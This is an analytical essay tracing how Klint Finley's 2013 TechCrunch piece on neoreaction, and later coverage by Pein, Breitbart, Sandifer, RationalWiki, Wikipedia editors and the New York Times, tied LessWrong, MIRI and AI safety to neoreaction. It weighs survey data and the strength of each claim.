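# Klint Finley's 2013 article on neoreaction and later press accounts of rationalists and AI safety

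## What the 2013 TechCrunch article said about LessWrong and MIRI

On 22 November 2013, the start-up news site TechCrunch published "Geeks for Monarchy: The Rise of the Neoreactionaries" by the journalist Klint Finley. The article describes neoreaction, a movement of bloggers who reject democracy and equality and want a monarch or chief executive to run the state. The programmer Curtis Yarvin began the movement in 2007 on his blog Unqualified Reservations, writing as Mencius Moldbug. Finley also briefly mentioned LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two institutions that had little to do with monarchism. LessWrong is a forum that formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members, usually called rationalists, discuss how to reason well and worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, to work on those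 dangers.

Finley gave LessWrong and MIRI one sentence each. Other writers later used the same association with neoreaction to make much larger arguments about rationalists and AI safety, so the article's exact wording matters.

### The text of the article

On his own blog, Technoccult (2013), Finley introduced the column as a look at "one of the weirdest political subcultures on the web". He spent most of the column explaining neoreactionary ideas, including the case against democracy and Yarvin's plan for small states that are run like companies and compete for residents. He also explained "the Cathedral", Yarvin's name for the universities, newspapers and civil servants who together decide which opinions are respectable. He dwelt on "human biodiversity", a label used by people who hold that races differ genetically in intelligence, which Finley called a new name for scientific racism.

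Finley's TechCrunch article mentions LessWrong once, in the third paragraph. He wrote that neoreactionaries "crop-up on tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong", where they hold "cryptic conversations" about Moldbug and the Cathedral. (Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers.) He gave no examples, usernames or numbers, and in the next sentence he added that neoreactionaries "aren't exactly rampant in the tech industry". *Reliable Sources: The Story of David Gerard*, a much later essay about a Wikipedia editor, reasonably calls the mention "a glancing, single-sentence note".

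Later in the article, MIRI appears among a series of connections to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel had co-founded the Seasteading Institute with Patri Friedman, who had recommended Yarvin's blog. Thiel's fund had invested in a company of Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur whose email about the article would surface years later. A co-founder of Yarvin's start-up had held a Thiel Fellowship. Michael Anissimov, one of the neoreactionary bloggers, had been media director of the "Thiel-backed Machine Intelligence Institute" (Finley omitted "Research" from the name). Finley added, "I'm not actually suggesting that there's a conspiracy here," and did not necessarily think Thiel was a neoreactionary. He did argue that a certain set of ideas was spreading among start-ups, though he expected neoreaction proper to stay a tiny cult.

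MIRI appears in the article in a list about Thiel's money. Finley did not say what the institute works on, and AI risk, Yudkowsky's name and the word "rationalist" do not appear in the piece. LessWrong and MIRI are mentioned several paragraphs apart, and readers could not have learned from the article that Yudkowsky was behind both.

The article discusses Anissimov himself at greater length, but as a theorist of neoreaction. Finley quoted him on the finances of aristocracies and on the Cathedral, and put two of his posts on a reading list. Anissimov's old job handling publicity for MIRI connects only one former employee to neoreaction. Finley gave no dates, so the article doesn't establish whether Anissimov already held these views when he worked there.

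The article's main critic of neoreaction is Scott Alexander, the pen name of a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander had published his Anti-Reactionary FAQ, a very long rebuttal of neoreactionary claims, a month earlier. Finley quoted from its response to the claim that monarchies are stable, where Alexander argued that Elizabeth I, whose family faced six rebellions in two generations of rule, would have thought three centuries without a civil war in Britain a miracle. Four of the ten items Finley listed under the heading "Against Neoreaction" are by Alexander.

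Finley reported that neoreactionaries showed up on LessWrong, but he did not mention that Alexander, the critic he relied on most, was also one of the site's best-known writers, under the name Yvain. He also left out that Alexander had written a sympathetic summary of neoreaction earlier the same year, before writing the refutation. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a later and much less friendly account, mentions both facts.

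### Five claims of increasing strength

People who connect neoreaction with rationalists have meant quite different things by it. There are at least five claims in circulation, and each takes more evidence to establish than the one above it:

- The shared-venue claim: neoreactionaries took part in rationalist forums. A few threads would prove it.
- The shared-people claim: the two groups had members, staff or funders in common. This takes names.
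- The origin claim: neoreaction grew out of LessWrong. This takes a history of how neoreactionaries came to their views.
- The gateway claim: rationalist writing leads its readers towards far-right views. For this one would have to follow readers over time, and compare them with similar people who read something else.
- The shared-ideas claim: rationalist or AI safety thinking is itself close to far-right thinking. This is a claim about content, and it could be true even if no neoreactionary had ever posted on LessWrong.

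Finley made the first two. The "crop-up" sentence is a shared-venue claim, and Anissimov's job and Thiel's money make up a shared-people claim.

Finley traced neoreaction to Yarvin, who commented on a blog called 2blowhards before starting his own in 2007. He credited the libertarian blogger Arnold Kling with supplying the name in 2010 and the philosopher Nick Land with coining "dark enlightenment". He listed older writers such as Thomas Carlyle and Julius Evola as influences, and described many of the recruits as disappointed libertarians. His account of the movement's origins does not include LessWrong.

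Two passages might be read as making the stronger claims, but neither does. Finley thought it easy to see why the ideology would appeal to "white male geeks", since it casts them as both natural rulers and victims, but he did not link that appeal to anything they might have read on LessWrong. He also wrote that neoreactionary ideas overlap heavily with pickup artistry, seasteading (the project of founding new states at sea) and scientific racism, but he did not list reasoning about probability or fear of AI.

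### Replies in late 2013

Neoreactionaries mostly found the article too narrow. In *Ready For Prime Time?*, Pollack, a blogger who described himself as sympathetic to the movement, agreed with a fellow blogger that there was more to the movement than "a gaggle of monarchists". He also noted that Finley's comment section had attracted quite a few neoreactionary bloggers.

Yarvin attacked Alexander in remarks that LessWrong users copied into the forum's weekly thread for miscellaneous talk, *Open Thread, November 23-30, 2013* (2013). He called Alexander a disciple of the "equally humorless 'rationalist' movement Less Wrong", which he compared to Robespierre's Cult of Reason and Lenin's museums of atheism. He argued that reason is wisdom and wisdom has no formula, so a movement that tries to teach people to be reasonable is pursuing the most ridiculous of beliefs. Yarvin thus brought the word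 "rationalist" into this exchange, and he meant it as an insult. As the founder of neoreaction, he rejected LessWrong's central project, which is decent evidence against a strong form of the claim that the two movements shared ideas. It is much weaker evidence about whether some of his readers had come from LessWrong.

The forum's users took the attack in fairly good humour. One pointed out that the community's main recruiting text was a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, and another said that being called "humorless" was what hurt. One commenter thought Yarvin was partly right, because LessWrong had no reliable way of telling whether anybody was getting wiser. Someone replied that Alexander's writing was among the most charitable anywhere online. Another commenter said the attack closely resembled one from the far left a few months earlier.

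Neoreactionaries also posted in the thread. Anissimov recommended a book against democracy. Another post came from the co-founder of More Right, the group blog that he and Anissimov ran, which had started earlier in 2013 and whose name is a play on LessWrong. He wrote that he had expected hostile coverage if a journalist ever noticed them, but "What I didn't know was it would still hurt." The discussion that followed was a fair example of what Finley had described, except that the neoreactionaries had to argue for their position. One user asked what neoreaction was, and another asked what "HBD", the usual abbreviation of human biodiversity, stood for. A third could see reasons to dislike democracy but not why anyone would go back to a system that had already failed. When a neoreactionary replied that anyone who accepted the criticism of democracy was already more or less one of them, another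 user called this a package deal because it made people sign up to a whole programme for agreeing with one part of it.

A year earlier, in a November 2012 LessWrong discussion about Yarvin's supposed popularity there, Yudkowsky wrote: "Politics mindkilled him; he cannot separate the normative and the descriptive." ("Mindkilled" is forum slang for a person whose partisanship has overcome their reasoning.) This criticised Yarvin's thinking but did not take a position on the movement. According to RationalWiki's *Neoreactionary movement*, which mocks neoreactionaries and is also harsh on Yudkowsky, he later rejected neoreaction explicitly, citing Alexander's FAQ. He seems to have spoken up within days of Finley's article, because somebody in the open thread asked the More Right co-founder whether he was bitter about the journalist or about "Eliezer". The RationalWiki article adds that the neoreactionaries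 took offence and left LessWrong, many of them for the comment section of Alexander's blog. LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* later described neoreaction as "notoriously adjacent" and listed Yudkowsky and Alexander as people who had refuted it.

### How many neoreactionaries LessWrong had

The claim that neoreactionaries and rationalists shared a venue is true, but it would be true whether five people were involved or five hundred. LessWrong ran a yearly survey that asked its readers about politics, and Alexander helped run it.

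| Survey | Respondents | Label | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | Reactionary | 30 | 2.5% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Reactionary | 40 | 2.4% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | Neoreactionary | 29 | 1.9% |

The figure of 3% that people on the forum sometimes quoted looks like the 2012 result rounded up. The share amounts to between 29 and 40 people a year. *2012 Survey Results* also has a more detailed question on politics, to which 19 people answered "Moldbuggian" and five "Monarchist". Adding these to the 30 could count some people twice, because the same respondents could answer both questions. For comparison, 429 people in that survey called themselves progressives and 22 called themselves communists. The small drop in *2014 Survey Results* may mean nothing, because the label had changed.

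These counts include only people who chose to take the survey. Alexander's write-up for 2012 warned that many people close to the community had never taken it, and any neoreactionary who had already moved to More Right would also be missing. The survey also counted silent readers, who made up about half of the respondents. If neoreactionaries were as likely to post as other respondents, about 15 of the 29 in 2014 had ever posted. That is close to Alexander's estimate that year, in the LessWrong thread *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*, of "like ten of them here total".

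Eruditorum Press, however, cites numerous former participants who remember "a significant chunk" of the community as vocally neoreactionary. Both accounts can be right if a small group posted a lot or provoked many posts from others. The 2014 thread ran to 621 comments, and one participant observed that posts opening with a version of "I am not a neoreactionary, but" seemed to outnumber posts by actual neoreactionaries. He thought the subject strongly appealed to the forum because it was radical, unfamiliar and impossible to debate in most other places. Alexander described a feedback loop in which people who associated LessWrong with neoreaction came there to ask about it, and the conspicuous discussion led more people to make the association and come to ask.

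Counting self-described neoreactionaries also misses people who held some of the same ideas but didn't use the name. *2014 Survey Results* reports how respondents rated political ideas from 1 (bad) to 5 (great). Immigration averaged 4.0 and feminism 3.67. Human biodiversity, which Finley had described as underpinning much of neoreaction, averaged 2.93, and at least a quarter of the 1,321 people who rated it gave it a 4 or a 5. That group is much larger than the 2% who called themselves neoreactionaries, and it is a better starting point for arguing the shared-ideas claim than the "crop-up" sentence. But the result concerns only one idea, and most of the people who rated it highly evidently did not want a monarchy.

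None of these numbers can settle the origin claim, because the surveys measured the share of LessWrong readers who were neoreactionaries, while the claim is about the share of neoreactionaries who came through LessWrong. Suppose that 30 neoreactionaries read the forum. Up to 30% of the movement could have come through LessWrong if it had 100 members, but at most 1% if it had 3,000. The survey result would be 2% in either case. Even knowing what share of neoreactionaries read LessWrong would not quite settle the claim, since some may have read Yarvin first and found LessWrong afterwards.

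Nobody had counted neoreactionaries in this way, so the remaining evidence is testimony and dates. Some of the testimony favours the origin claim. More Right's founders said they had begun by studying what cognitive science shows about the failings of human reasoning, LessWrong's favourite subject, and had ended up with nineteenth-century gentlemen denouncing democracy. The person who started the thread *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* had discovered the movement through LessWrong. Another participant had met it nowhere else, except when a friend sent him Finley's article, convinced that somebody had hoaxed the reporter. A commenter in the same thread made the gateway claim as a compliment, arguing that LessWrong's habits of thought, including its game theory and its interest in taboos, prepared intelligent liberals for neoreactionary conclusions.

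The dates suggest that neoreaction's founder, at least, did not come to his views through LessWrong. Yarvin started Unqualified Reservations in 2007, and LessWrong opened in 2009. He already had his own blog and doctrine when he began commenting on Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed. He commented there a good deal, so the two circles were in contact almost from the start.

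## How Pein, Breitbart and Sandifer retold the connection, 2014 to 2017

Six months after Finley's article, the journalist Corey Pein published an angrier one about many of the same people, *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich* (The Baffler, May 2014). Pein acknowledged that TechCrunch "first introduced me to Moldbug", so he certainly drew on Finley's article, but not for anything about rationalists. He did not mention LessWrong, MIRI or the dangers of AI.

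### Pein's investors

Pein opened with Justine Tunney, a Google engineer who in March 2014 had petitioned the White House to pension off all government employees, hand administration to the tech industry and make Google's Eric Schmidt chief executive of America. He traced the first demand to a talk that Yarvin gave in 2012. (Tunney has consistently denied being a neoreactionary, according to RationalWiki's *Neoreactionary movement*, and Anissimov tried to purge her from the movement anyway.)

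Pein was more interested in the investors. Balaji Srinivasan had told an audience of start-up founders that Silicon Valley should "exit" and build an opt-in society outside the United States. He called the government, the publishers and the universities "the paper belt", and Pein took this to be another name for Yarvin's Cathedral. Peter Thiel had invested in Yarvin's company, Tlon. He had written in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and had told Stanford students in 2012 that a start-up is basically structured as a monarchy.

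This amounts to two claims about investors, that they had ties to people in neoreaction and that they shared its ideas. The evidence for the first is good, because Thiel's investments are documented. The second relies on similarities between their ideas. Srinivasan never mentioned Moldbug in his speech, and Pein conceded that Thiel had not endorsed neoreaction and that Thiel's writing had only "a whiff of something Moldbuggy."

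Pein names nearly the same people as Finley's list of those connected to Thiel, including Srinivasan, Patri Friedman and Yarvin's co-founder. He leaves out Anissimov and MIRI, the only item on the list related to AI. Pein may have taken the names from Finley or gathered them himself from public facts. He also thought TechCrunch had treated neoreaction as a curiosity and overlooked how far rich backers could carry fringe ideas. He later wrote a book about Silicon Valley, *Live Work Work Work Die* (2018).

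In January 2015, Harper's published a long article by Sam Frank about rationalists, whom its subtitle called the "apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". Frank emphasized Yudkowsky and the fear of AI, while Finley had emphasized neither.

### Breitbart's origin claim

The origin claim came from the right-wing news site Breitbart, which published "An Establishment Conservative's Guide to the Alt-Right" by Allum Bokhari and Milo Yiannopoulos on 29 March 2016. The alt-right was a loose online movement with white nationalists at its core, and it was then rallying to Donald Trump. Bokhari and Yiannopoulos liked much of it and counted the neoreactionaries as its intellectuals.

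James_Miller (2017), in *LW mentioned in influential 2016 Milo article on the Alt-Right*, copied the relevant passage for LessWrong's readers. The two Breitbart journalists wrote that neoreactionaries had "appeared quite by accident, growing from debates on LessWrong.com". They said the forum had urged its members to think like machines and to strip away self-censorship and concern for other people's feelings, which naturally produced heretics. This is also a gateway claim, though they meant it as praise. They gave no names, dates or threads in support and did not credit Finley.

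The LessWrong user Zack_M_Davis replied to Miller that this was historically wrong. He was sure that far more people read both LessWrong and Yarvin than one would expect for two random blogs, but he thought this was because Yudkowsky and Yarvin both attract "a certain type of contrarian nerd", not because either site produced the other. Another user argued that neoreactionaries look to traditions that have lasted, while rationalists trust explicit reasoning, which makes rationalists more like the universities and newspapers that neoreactionaries despise.

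Davis's explanation fits what is known about Yarvin, who had his doctrine before LessWrong opened, but it fits some of the followers less well. In the same discussion the user Vaniver, who also rejected the Breitbart account, said he knew neoreactionaries who had found each other on LessWrong and then set up their own blogs. He also said that training people to notice their biases had probably pushed some of them towards the alt-right, though he thought it silly to call that the normal result. LessWrong could have helped the movement recruit and organise without having started it.

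It is unclear where Bokhari and Yiannopoulos got the idea. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How Breitbart and Milo Smuggled White Nationalism*, a 2017 report based on leaked emails, describes how they wrote the guide. Yiannopoulos asked Yarvin and others what to include, and Yarvin answered at length. Bokhari turned the replies into a draft, and Yiannopoulos sent Yarvin at least two versions for review. The blogger TracingWoodgrains, in *Reliable Sources* (2024), asked both men about the LessWrong sentence. Yiannopoulos could not remember the context, and Bokhari did not answer. TracingWoodgrains guessed that they had loosely copied it from RationalWiki. If so, and if the sentence was already in the drafts, Yarvin, the founder of neoreaction, let a false account of his movement's origins pass at least twice, perhaps because he did not care.

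A year later, James_Miller counted 32,760 Facebook shares of the guide. Outlets including the New York Times, the New Yorker and CNN cited it. One commenter under Miller's post gloomily predicted that Wikipedia would use the guide as a reliable source on LessWrong.

### Sandifer's three thinkers

The fullest attempt to discuss rationalists and neoreactionaries together was *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, by Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic known for her writing on Doctor Who. She raised money for the book on Kickstarter in May 2016, and an edition with further essays on the alt-right followed in 2017. The long title essay is about Yudkowsky, Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land.

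The basilisk in the title comes from LessWrong, where a user called Roko posted an argument in 2010 that runs roughly as follows. If a benevolent superintelligence will exist one day, it would want people in the past to have worked harder on building it, because the sooner it exists, the more people it can save. It can't influence them directly, but people alive now can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and didn't help, they may help out of fear. The machine would therefore have a reason to be the kind that punishes, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of people who had died by then. The threat works only on those who have heard of it, so reading the argument puts a person in danger, as looking at a basilisk does in the legend.

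One good objection is that punishing anyone would gain the machine nothing once it exists, since the past is already fixed. Another is that people who reliably ignore blackmail give nobody a reason to try it on them. Yudkowsky deleted the post and forbade discussion of it, which made it famous. In her May 2016 post, Sandifer, the founder of Eruditorum Press, granted that the basilisk had not frightened many people and that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in it, but she was delighted by the way he had shut the discussion down.

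In Sandifer's reading, each of her three subjects runs into a thought that his own system leads to and that he can't deal with. Yudkowsky taught people to follow arguments wherever they led, but deleted one that he came across. For Yarvin, the thought is Marx. In an excerpt from *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, Sandifer observed that Yarvin keeps asking Marx's questions and starting from similar observations, yet never discussed him properly. In more than a million words, Yarvin mentioned Marx or Marxism only 113 times, compared with 469 mentions of Hitler. He also wrote a whole essay arguing that America is a communist country without mentioning Marx.

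Land's academic career focused on the violent destruction of the self and ended in a breakdown. Sandifer suggested that he found in neoreaction the end he had been looking for, then declined to take it. She thought Yarvin interested him because Yarvin reduced liberty to the right to leave, which implied that liberalism had always been neoreactionary underneath.

Sandifer's parallel is literary criticism, and it would hold even if the three men had never heard of one another. It is a weak shared-ideas claim, since it compares how the three systems break down and doesn't require Yudkowsky to share the others' politics. In the same excerpt, Sandifer distinguished the "neoreactionary movement proper" from the broader rationalist movement that Yudkowsky represents.

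Even so, some people took the book for a smear before it came out. Yudkowsky had raised the worry himself, and nydwracu, a blogger active in both circles, was telling people that the book was meant to slander rationalists. In her May 2016 post, Sandifer replied that "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary" and apologised in case she had ever suggested otherwise. She pointed out that the book also discusses the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon, and that nobody would conclude from this that Nick Land is black. She called Yudkowsky a crackpot, but said she had needed somebody in the book who wasn't evil, and counted him among its good guys.

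Sandifer then listed the ties that she thought made it natural to write about rationalism and neoreaction together. She claimed that the two shared venues and people, but her evidence varies in quality. Anissimov's career and Thiel's funding of both Yudkowsky and Yarvin are solid ties, and Finley had published both, though Sandifer did not mention him in the post. She also cited a novella by Land in which a character called Alex Scott explains Scott Alexander's theory about the Great Filter (a supposed obstacle that stops almost all life from spreading through space). The economist Robin Hanson coined that phrase, and he blogged at Overcoming Bias, where Yarvin used to comment. The novella is evidence of what Land was reading, but not of what Alexander or Hanson thought of neoreaction. Sandifer also wrote that Yarvin rejected Yudkowsky with the passion of an ex-believer, but she offered no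 evidence that he had ever been a believer.

nydwracu replied in the comments that the contents hardly mattered. The book would have the same effect on what he called "the false Yudkowsky-NRx narrative" if it held nothing but pictures of Teletubbies. He had a point, because many more people see a title than read a book, and this title joins neoreaction to a LessWrong in-joke. He also mentioned that only about a third of rationalists hadn't blocked him. Sandifer had cited him as a tie between the two groups, and on his own estimate most of one group wanted nothing to do with him.

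TracingWoodgrains, who is friendly with many rationalists but doesn't call himself one, later dismissed the title essay as "leftist free association". He was criticizing the man who had helped Sandifer write it, and did not engage with its argument about the three thinkers.

### RationalWiki and the friendly sovereign

That man was David Gerard, a system administrator, a Wikipedia administrator since 2004 and an old friend of Sandifer's. He had joined LessWrong in 2010 and posted more than three thousand comments before he left around 2014, increasingly disgusted. He was also among the most active editors of RationalWiki, a site that mocks pseudoscience and the far right and has no connection with the rationalists. He was the main author of its article on Roko's basilisk, and he predicted early on that the basilisk would be in every history of LessWrong. He was not far wrong, as an October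 2025 attack on Yudkowsky in the New Statesman (2025) still brought it up directly after Thiel's early funding of MIRI.

Gerard said that he had spent six months on Sandifer's book, "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". According to TracingWoodgrains, Sandifer thanked him for pointing her to sources and cited his basilisk article. From early 2014 Gerard had also worked on RationalWiki's page about neoreaction, *Neoreactionary movement*, adding LessWrong and Anissimov to its account. By March 2021 the page credited Finley's article with bringing neoreaction to attention outside the Bay Area and LessWrong. Sandifer very probably knew of Finley through Gerard, if not directly, but this is an inference from his help with her book.

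*The Silicon Ideology*, a 2016 essay by Josephine Armistead, may have drawn on the same RationalWiki page. Armistead treated neoreaction and the alt-right together as a new fascism that had emerged in tech capitals, a harsher judgment than Finley's. She began with a joke about kings from the novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*, and the same joke appears near the top of the RationalWiki page. Two writers seem unlikely to have chosen it independently, but either could have borrowed it from the other.

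RationalWiki's editors thought that neoreactionaries turned up on LessWrong because some of them shared its interest in transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond human limits. They also wrote, in *Neoreactionary movement*, that although Yudkowsky rejects neoreaction, MIRI's goal of a single friendly AI that rules human space for all time, for the good of all, closely resembles the neoreactionary goal. They cited "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that such an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

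The comparison holds in one respect. Yarvin argued in an early post that absolute power would work well if nobody could threaten it, and nobody could threaten an AI of this sort or vote it out. Its builders would also have decided beforehand how to work out what humanity wants, which a democrat has good reason to object to.

The comparison fails in other respects. Yarvin's plan for competing small states, which RationalWiki's editors described in the sentence after the comparison, relies on people being able to leave a bad one. With a single AI over all of human space, they would have nowhere to go. Yudkowsky's proposal also counts everybody's wishes, with no extra weight for kings or shareholders, while the first of Anissimov's six tenets of neoreaction is that people are not equal and never will be. And Yarvin recommended unaccountable rule because he thought it better than democracy, whereas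 Yudkowsky predicted that somebody will eventually build a machine too powerful to control and asked what goals it should have. His prediction may be wrong, but it is not monarchist.

Anissimov would have made a better example. He argued that ordinary people are too short-sighted to handle coming technologies, that leaving such power with them could end in human extinction, and that a new aristocracy should therefore keep it from them. He shared the fear of extinction with his old colleagues at MIRI. Land, by contrast, thought democracy and equality were delaying the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and he wanted it sooner. Because its two best-known writers on AI disagreed so widely, neoreaction had no settled view of AI that MIRI's could resemble.

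### The Wikipedia article on LessWrong

The effect of Finley's sentence is easiest to trace on Wikipedia. For years, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong said only that the forum had "been mentioned in articles about online monarchists and neo-reactionaries". TracingWoodgrains went through the page's public history to show how Gerard built on this. Wikipedia's editors may include only material published by sources they consider reliable, and Finley's sentence qualified because they considered TechCrunch reliable.

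Soon after the Kickstarter for Sandifer's book, Gerard stopped another editor from deleting the mention of neoreaction, and then from balancing it with a list of topics more common on the forum. When somebody objected that neoreaction wasn't popular on LessWrong, he added the survey result of under 2%. He later questioned the survey's reliability, removed the result and gave neoreaction its own section. He also cited a review of Sandifer's book by Adam Riggio, a mutual acquaintance. He cited the Breitbart guide too, as the commenter under Miller's post had feared, and an article in the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine that made the same origin claim.

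In 2019 the editor PDVk complained that all the sources for the section derived from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or from RationalWiki. The complaint is mostly right about the book review, since Riggio was reviewing a book that Gerard had helped to research. It is a guess about the German article. TracingWoodgrains made the same guess, but the newspaper told him that it no longer had the notes. The complaint is wrong about Finley, who published his TechCrunch article before Gerard had edited either page on the subject. TracingWoodgrains himself calls that article excellent and its remark about LessWrong accurate. So Gerard did not invent the shared-venue claim, but he gave it too much space by surrounding one accurate sentence with weaker sources until it filled a section.

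Gerard declined to answer TracingWoodgrains, saying he couldn't see it as a productive use of his time. But he had defended himself on Wikipedia and LessWrong over the years. When an editor asked whether the section on neoreaction was needed, he asked what the reliable sources said, as Wikipedia's rules tell editors to do. He argued that sources referring back to him only showed that he was an expert on the subject. He also denied that he and the rationalists were two parties to a quarrel, saying they were advocates of a fringe movement and he was not. The section stayed. In 2021, after the New York Times published its article on Scott Alexander's blog, Wikipedia's editors voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander because they found he had a conflict of interest.

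TracingWoodgrains admits that he is not a neutral observer. His account of the edits is easy to check, but he is speculating when he explains Gerard's behavior as that of a spurned lover of an older internet. His most useful contribution may be an interview with Anissimov, which supplies the dates that Finley left out. Anissimov said that he began volunteering for the institute around 2002, started reading Yarvin in 2008 or 2009, and kept quiet about it at work for fear of alienating his friends. He spoke openly only after the institute let him go in 2012. If he remembers correctly, MIRI employed a reader of Yarvin for several years without knowing it. TracingWoodgrains also says that Anissimov founded More Right in response to Alexander's rebuttal, which can't be right, because the blog was older than the rebuttal.

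When TracingWoodgrains posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thanked him for the work but thought he had understated the link between LessWrong and neoreaction. The commenter wrote that even if the two groups had once been distinct, they no longer seemed to be, and that the connection was no longer purely online. He cited a party that Yarvin had recently held after Manifest, a conference that many rationalists attend.

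## The 2021 New York Times article on Slate Star Codex

In February 2021 the New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", an article by the technology reporter Cade Metz about Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. Metz cited Finley's TechCrunch article but made a much larger argument. He thought the public should worry that investors and heads of AI companies were reading a blog where white supremacists commented.

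### The deleted blog

"Scott Alexander" is the writer's first and middle names, and the Times intended to print his surname. In *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021), Alexander recalled objecting that patients shouldn't be able to read their psychiatrist's daily thoughts, and that strangers sometimes stalk or attack bloggers whose names become public. When the newspaper would not change its plan, he deleted the blog in June 2020 and replaced it with a protest post. By his count, 513,000 people read the post. Between 7,500 and 8,000 people signed a petition on his behalf.

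At that stage people expected a friendly article. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who knew the rationalists well but was not quite one himself, reported in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* (2020) that it would be positive. Metz had told Aaronson that the community's early warnings about covid had helped draw him to the story. Alexander left his job, opened his own practice, and in January 2021 resumed blogging, on Substack, under his real name, Scott Siskind. The Times published its article on 13 February.

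Alexander believes the newspaper turned on him for embarrassing it. His evidence is that people "in the know" had warned him it would. The journalist Matthew Yglesias called the article "terrible" in his newsletter, Slow Boring, but thought Alexander's view of it was too conspiratorial.

### From a comment section to Silicon Valley

Metz introduced the rationalists as people who wanted to re-examine the world through "cold and careful thought", with Slate Star Codex as their epicentre. He then showed that the blog had important readers. Sam Altman, by then the head of OpenAI, told him it was essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had endorsed it. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe read it, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz followed it on Twitter.

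Metz also connected the rationalists to AI companies through the fear of AI. He described Yudkowsky as a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, shared the rationalists' belief that AI could turn against humanity, and Metz wrote that they therefore felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely. Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, complained that this made a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister, and that Metz had left out established AI experts, such as Stuart Russell, who credit Yudkowsky with a central role in the field. The complaint about tone seems fair, but it is still useful to know that people who feared AI were also building it, a fact that has nothing to do with neoreaction.

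The article introduced the far right in a passage about the blog's comments, quoted in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* (2021). David Friedman, an economist and regular commenter, praised the civil conversation among people who ranged from communists to anarcho-capitalists. Metz added that the voices included white supremacists and neo-fascists, and that according to Friedman only "social justice warriors" struggled to be heard. Metz also noted that Alexander had linked to Nick Land's blog, and cited posts criticising some feminists and affirmative action. He called Slate Star Codex "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche", which he said mattered because tech companies' decisions affect millions of people.

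Aaronson thought the article was disjointed but had a thesis, that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. Metz had discussed this idea while reporting. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and rationalist, later recalled talking with him about whether the blog was a "gateway" into right-wing extremism. She had suggested that he check by looking at the blog's annual reader survey, surveys of other populations, or traffic to right-wing sites. In the article, Metz wrote that Piper felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and that she wanted him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right".

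Her suggestions were good, but a yearly survey could not have shown whether far-right readers already held their views when they found the blog. Metz's evidence had the same gap. The presence of white supremacists in the comments is evidence that they shared a venue with the blog's other readers, and investors who follow a blog have presumably read some of it, but neither fact shows that anyone changed their mind.

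Metz perhaps came closest to showing the blog's influence with the case of James Damore, whom Google fired over a memo about the shortage of women in technical jobs. Metz reported that a Reddit reader had noticed similarities between the memo and Alexander's writing. Reason magazine objected that Metz had misdescribed the memo, because Damore gave biological differences as only part of the explanation. Even a close resemblance would not show where Damore got his views.

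### TechCrunch and the "hostile reporter"

In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, Metz cited Finley, writing that TechCrunch had published an article exploring "the links between the neoreactionaries, the Rationalists and Silicon Valley". The citation documents Finley's influence on a Times reporter more than seven years later. But Metz overstated what Finley had written, since Finley had mentioned LessWrong only in passing.

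Metz then reported that Balaji Srinivasan and Yarvin had exchanged emails when the TechCrunch article came out. Srinivasan said they could not let that kind of story gain traction. If things got hot, he wrote, it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter". That audience would publish the reporter's private details and send hostile reporting to their advertisers, friends and contacts.

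Srinivasan does not name a reporter in the quoted words. Finley is the obvious candidate because his article prompted the exchange, but Srinivasan may have had someone else in mind, or no one in particular yet. He was also describing something they might do, and nothing in the quotation indicates that anyone did it. Boing Boing understood from the Times that Peter Thiel had taken part in the discussion and disagreed with the idea. Cavaliere reports in *Venture capitalist Balaji Srinivasan reportedly suggested doxxing a journalist* (2021) that Srinivasan did not answer Insider's request for comment. Finley seems not to have commented publicly.

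Boing Boing's writer thought Metz had buried his best material under a tenuous story about a blog, and was right as far as neoreaction goes. In 2014 Pein could only point out that Srinivasan's speeches sounded like Yarvin's essays. In his email to Yarvin, Srinivasan writes as an ally and treats the movement's readers as a force the two of them could use. The email is much better evidence that a prominent investor had ties to neoreaction than anything Finley or Pein had, but it is not evidence about LessWrong or Alexander.

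Alexander had some contact of his own with Srinivasan. In the post that introduced his Substack, he mentioned an email from Srinivasan full of "very creative suggestions for how to deal with journalists", and joked that the Geneva Convention ruled them out. Newcomer's *Weekend reading* (2021) presented this as typical of how Alexander stayed close to toxic people while seeming to distance himself from them. The joke also reads naturally as a refusal to follow the suggestions.

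### Objections to the article

The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* (2021) pointed out that people were arguing about half a dozen separate questions raised by the article, and that some of them had an interest in conflating these questions. For example, whether the Times should have printed Alexander's surname has no bearing on whether Metz described his views correctly.

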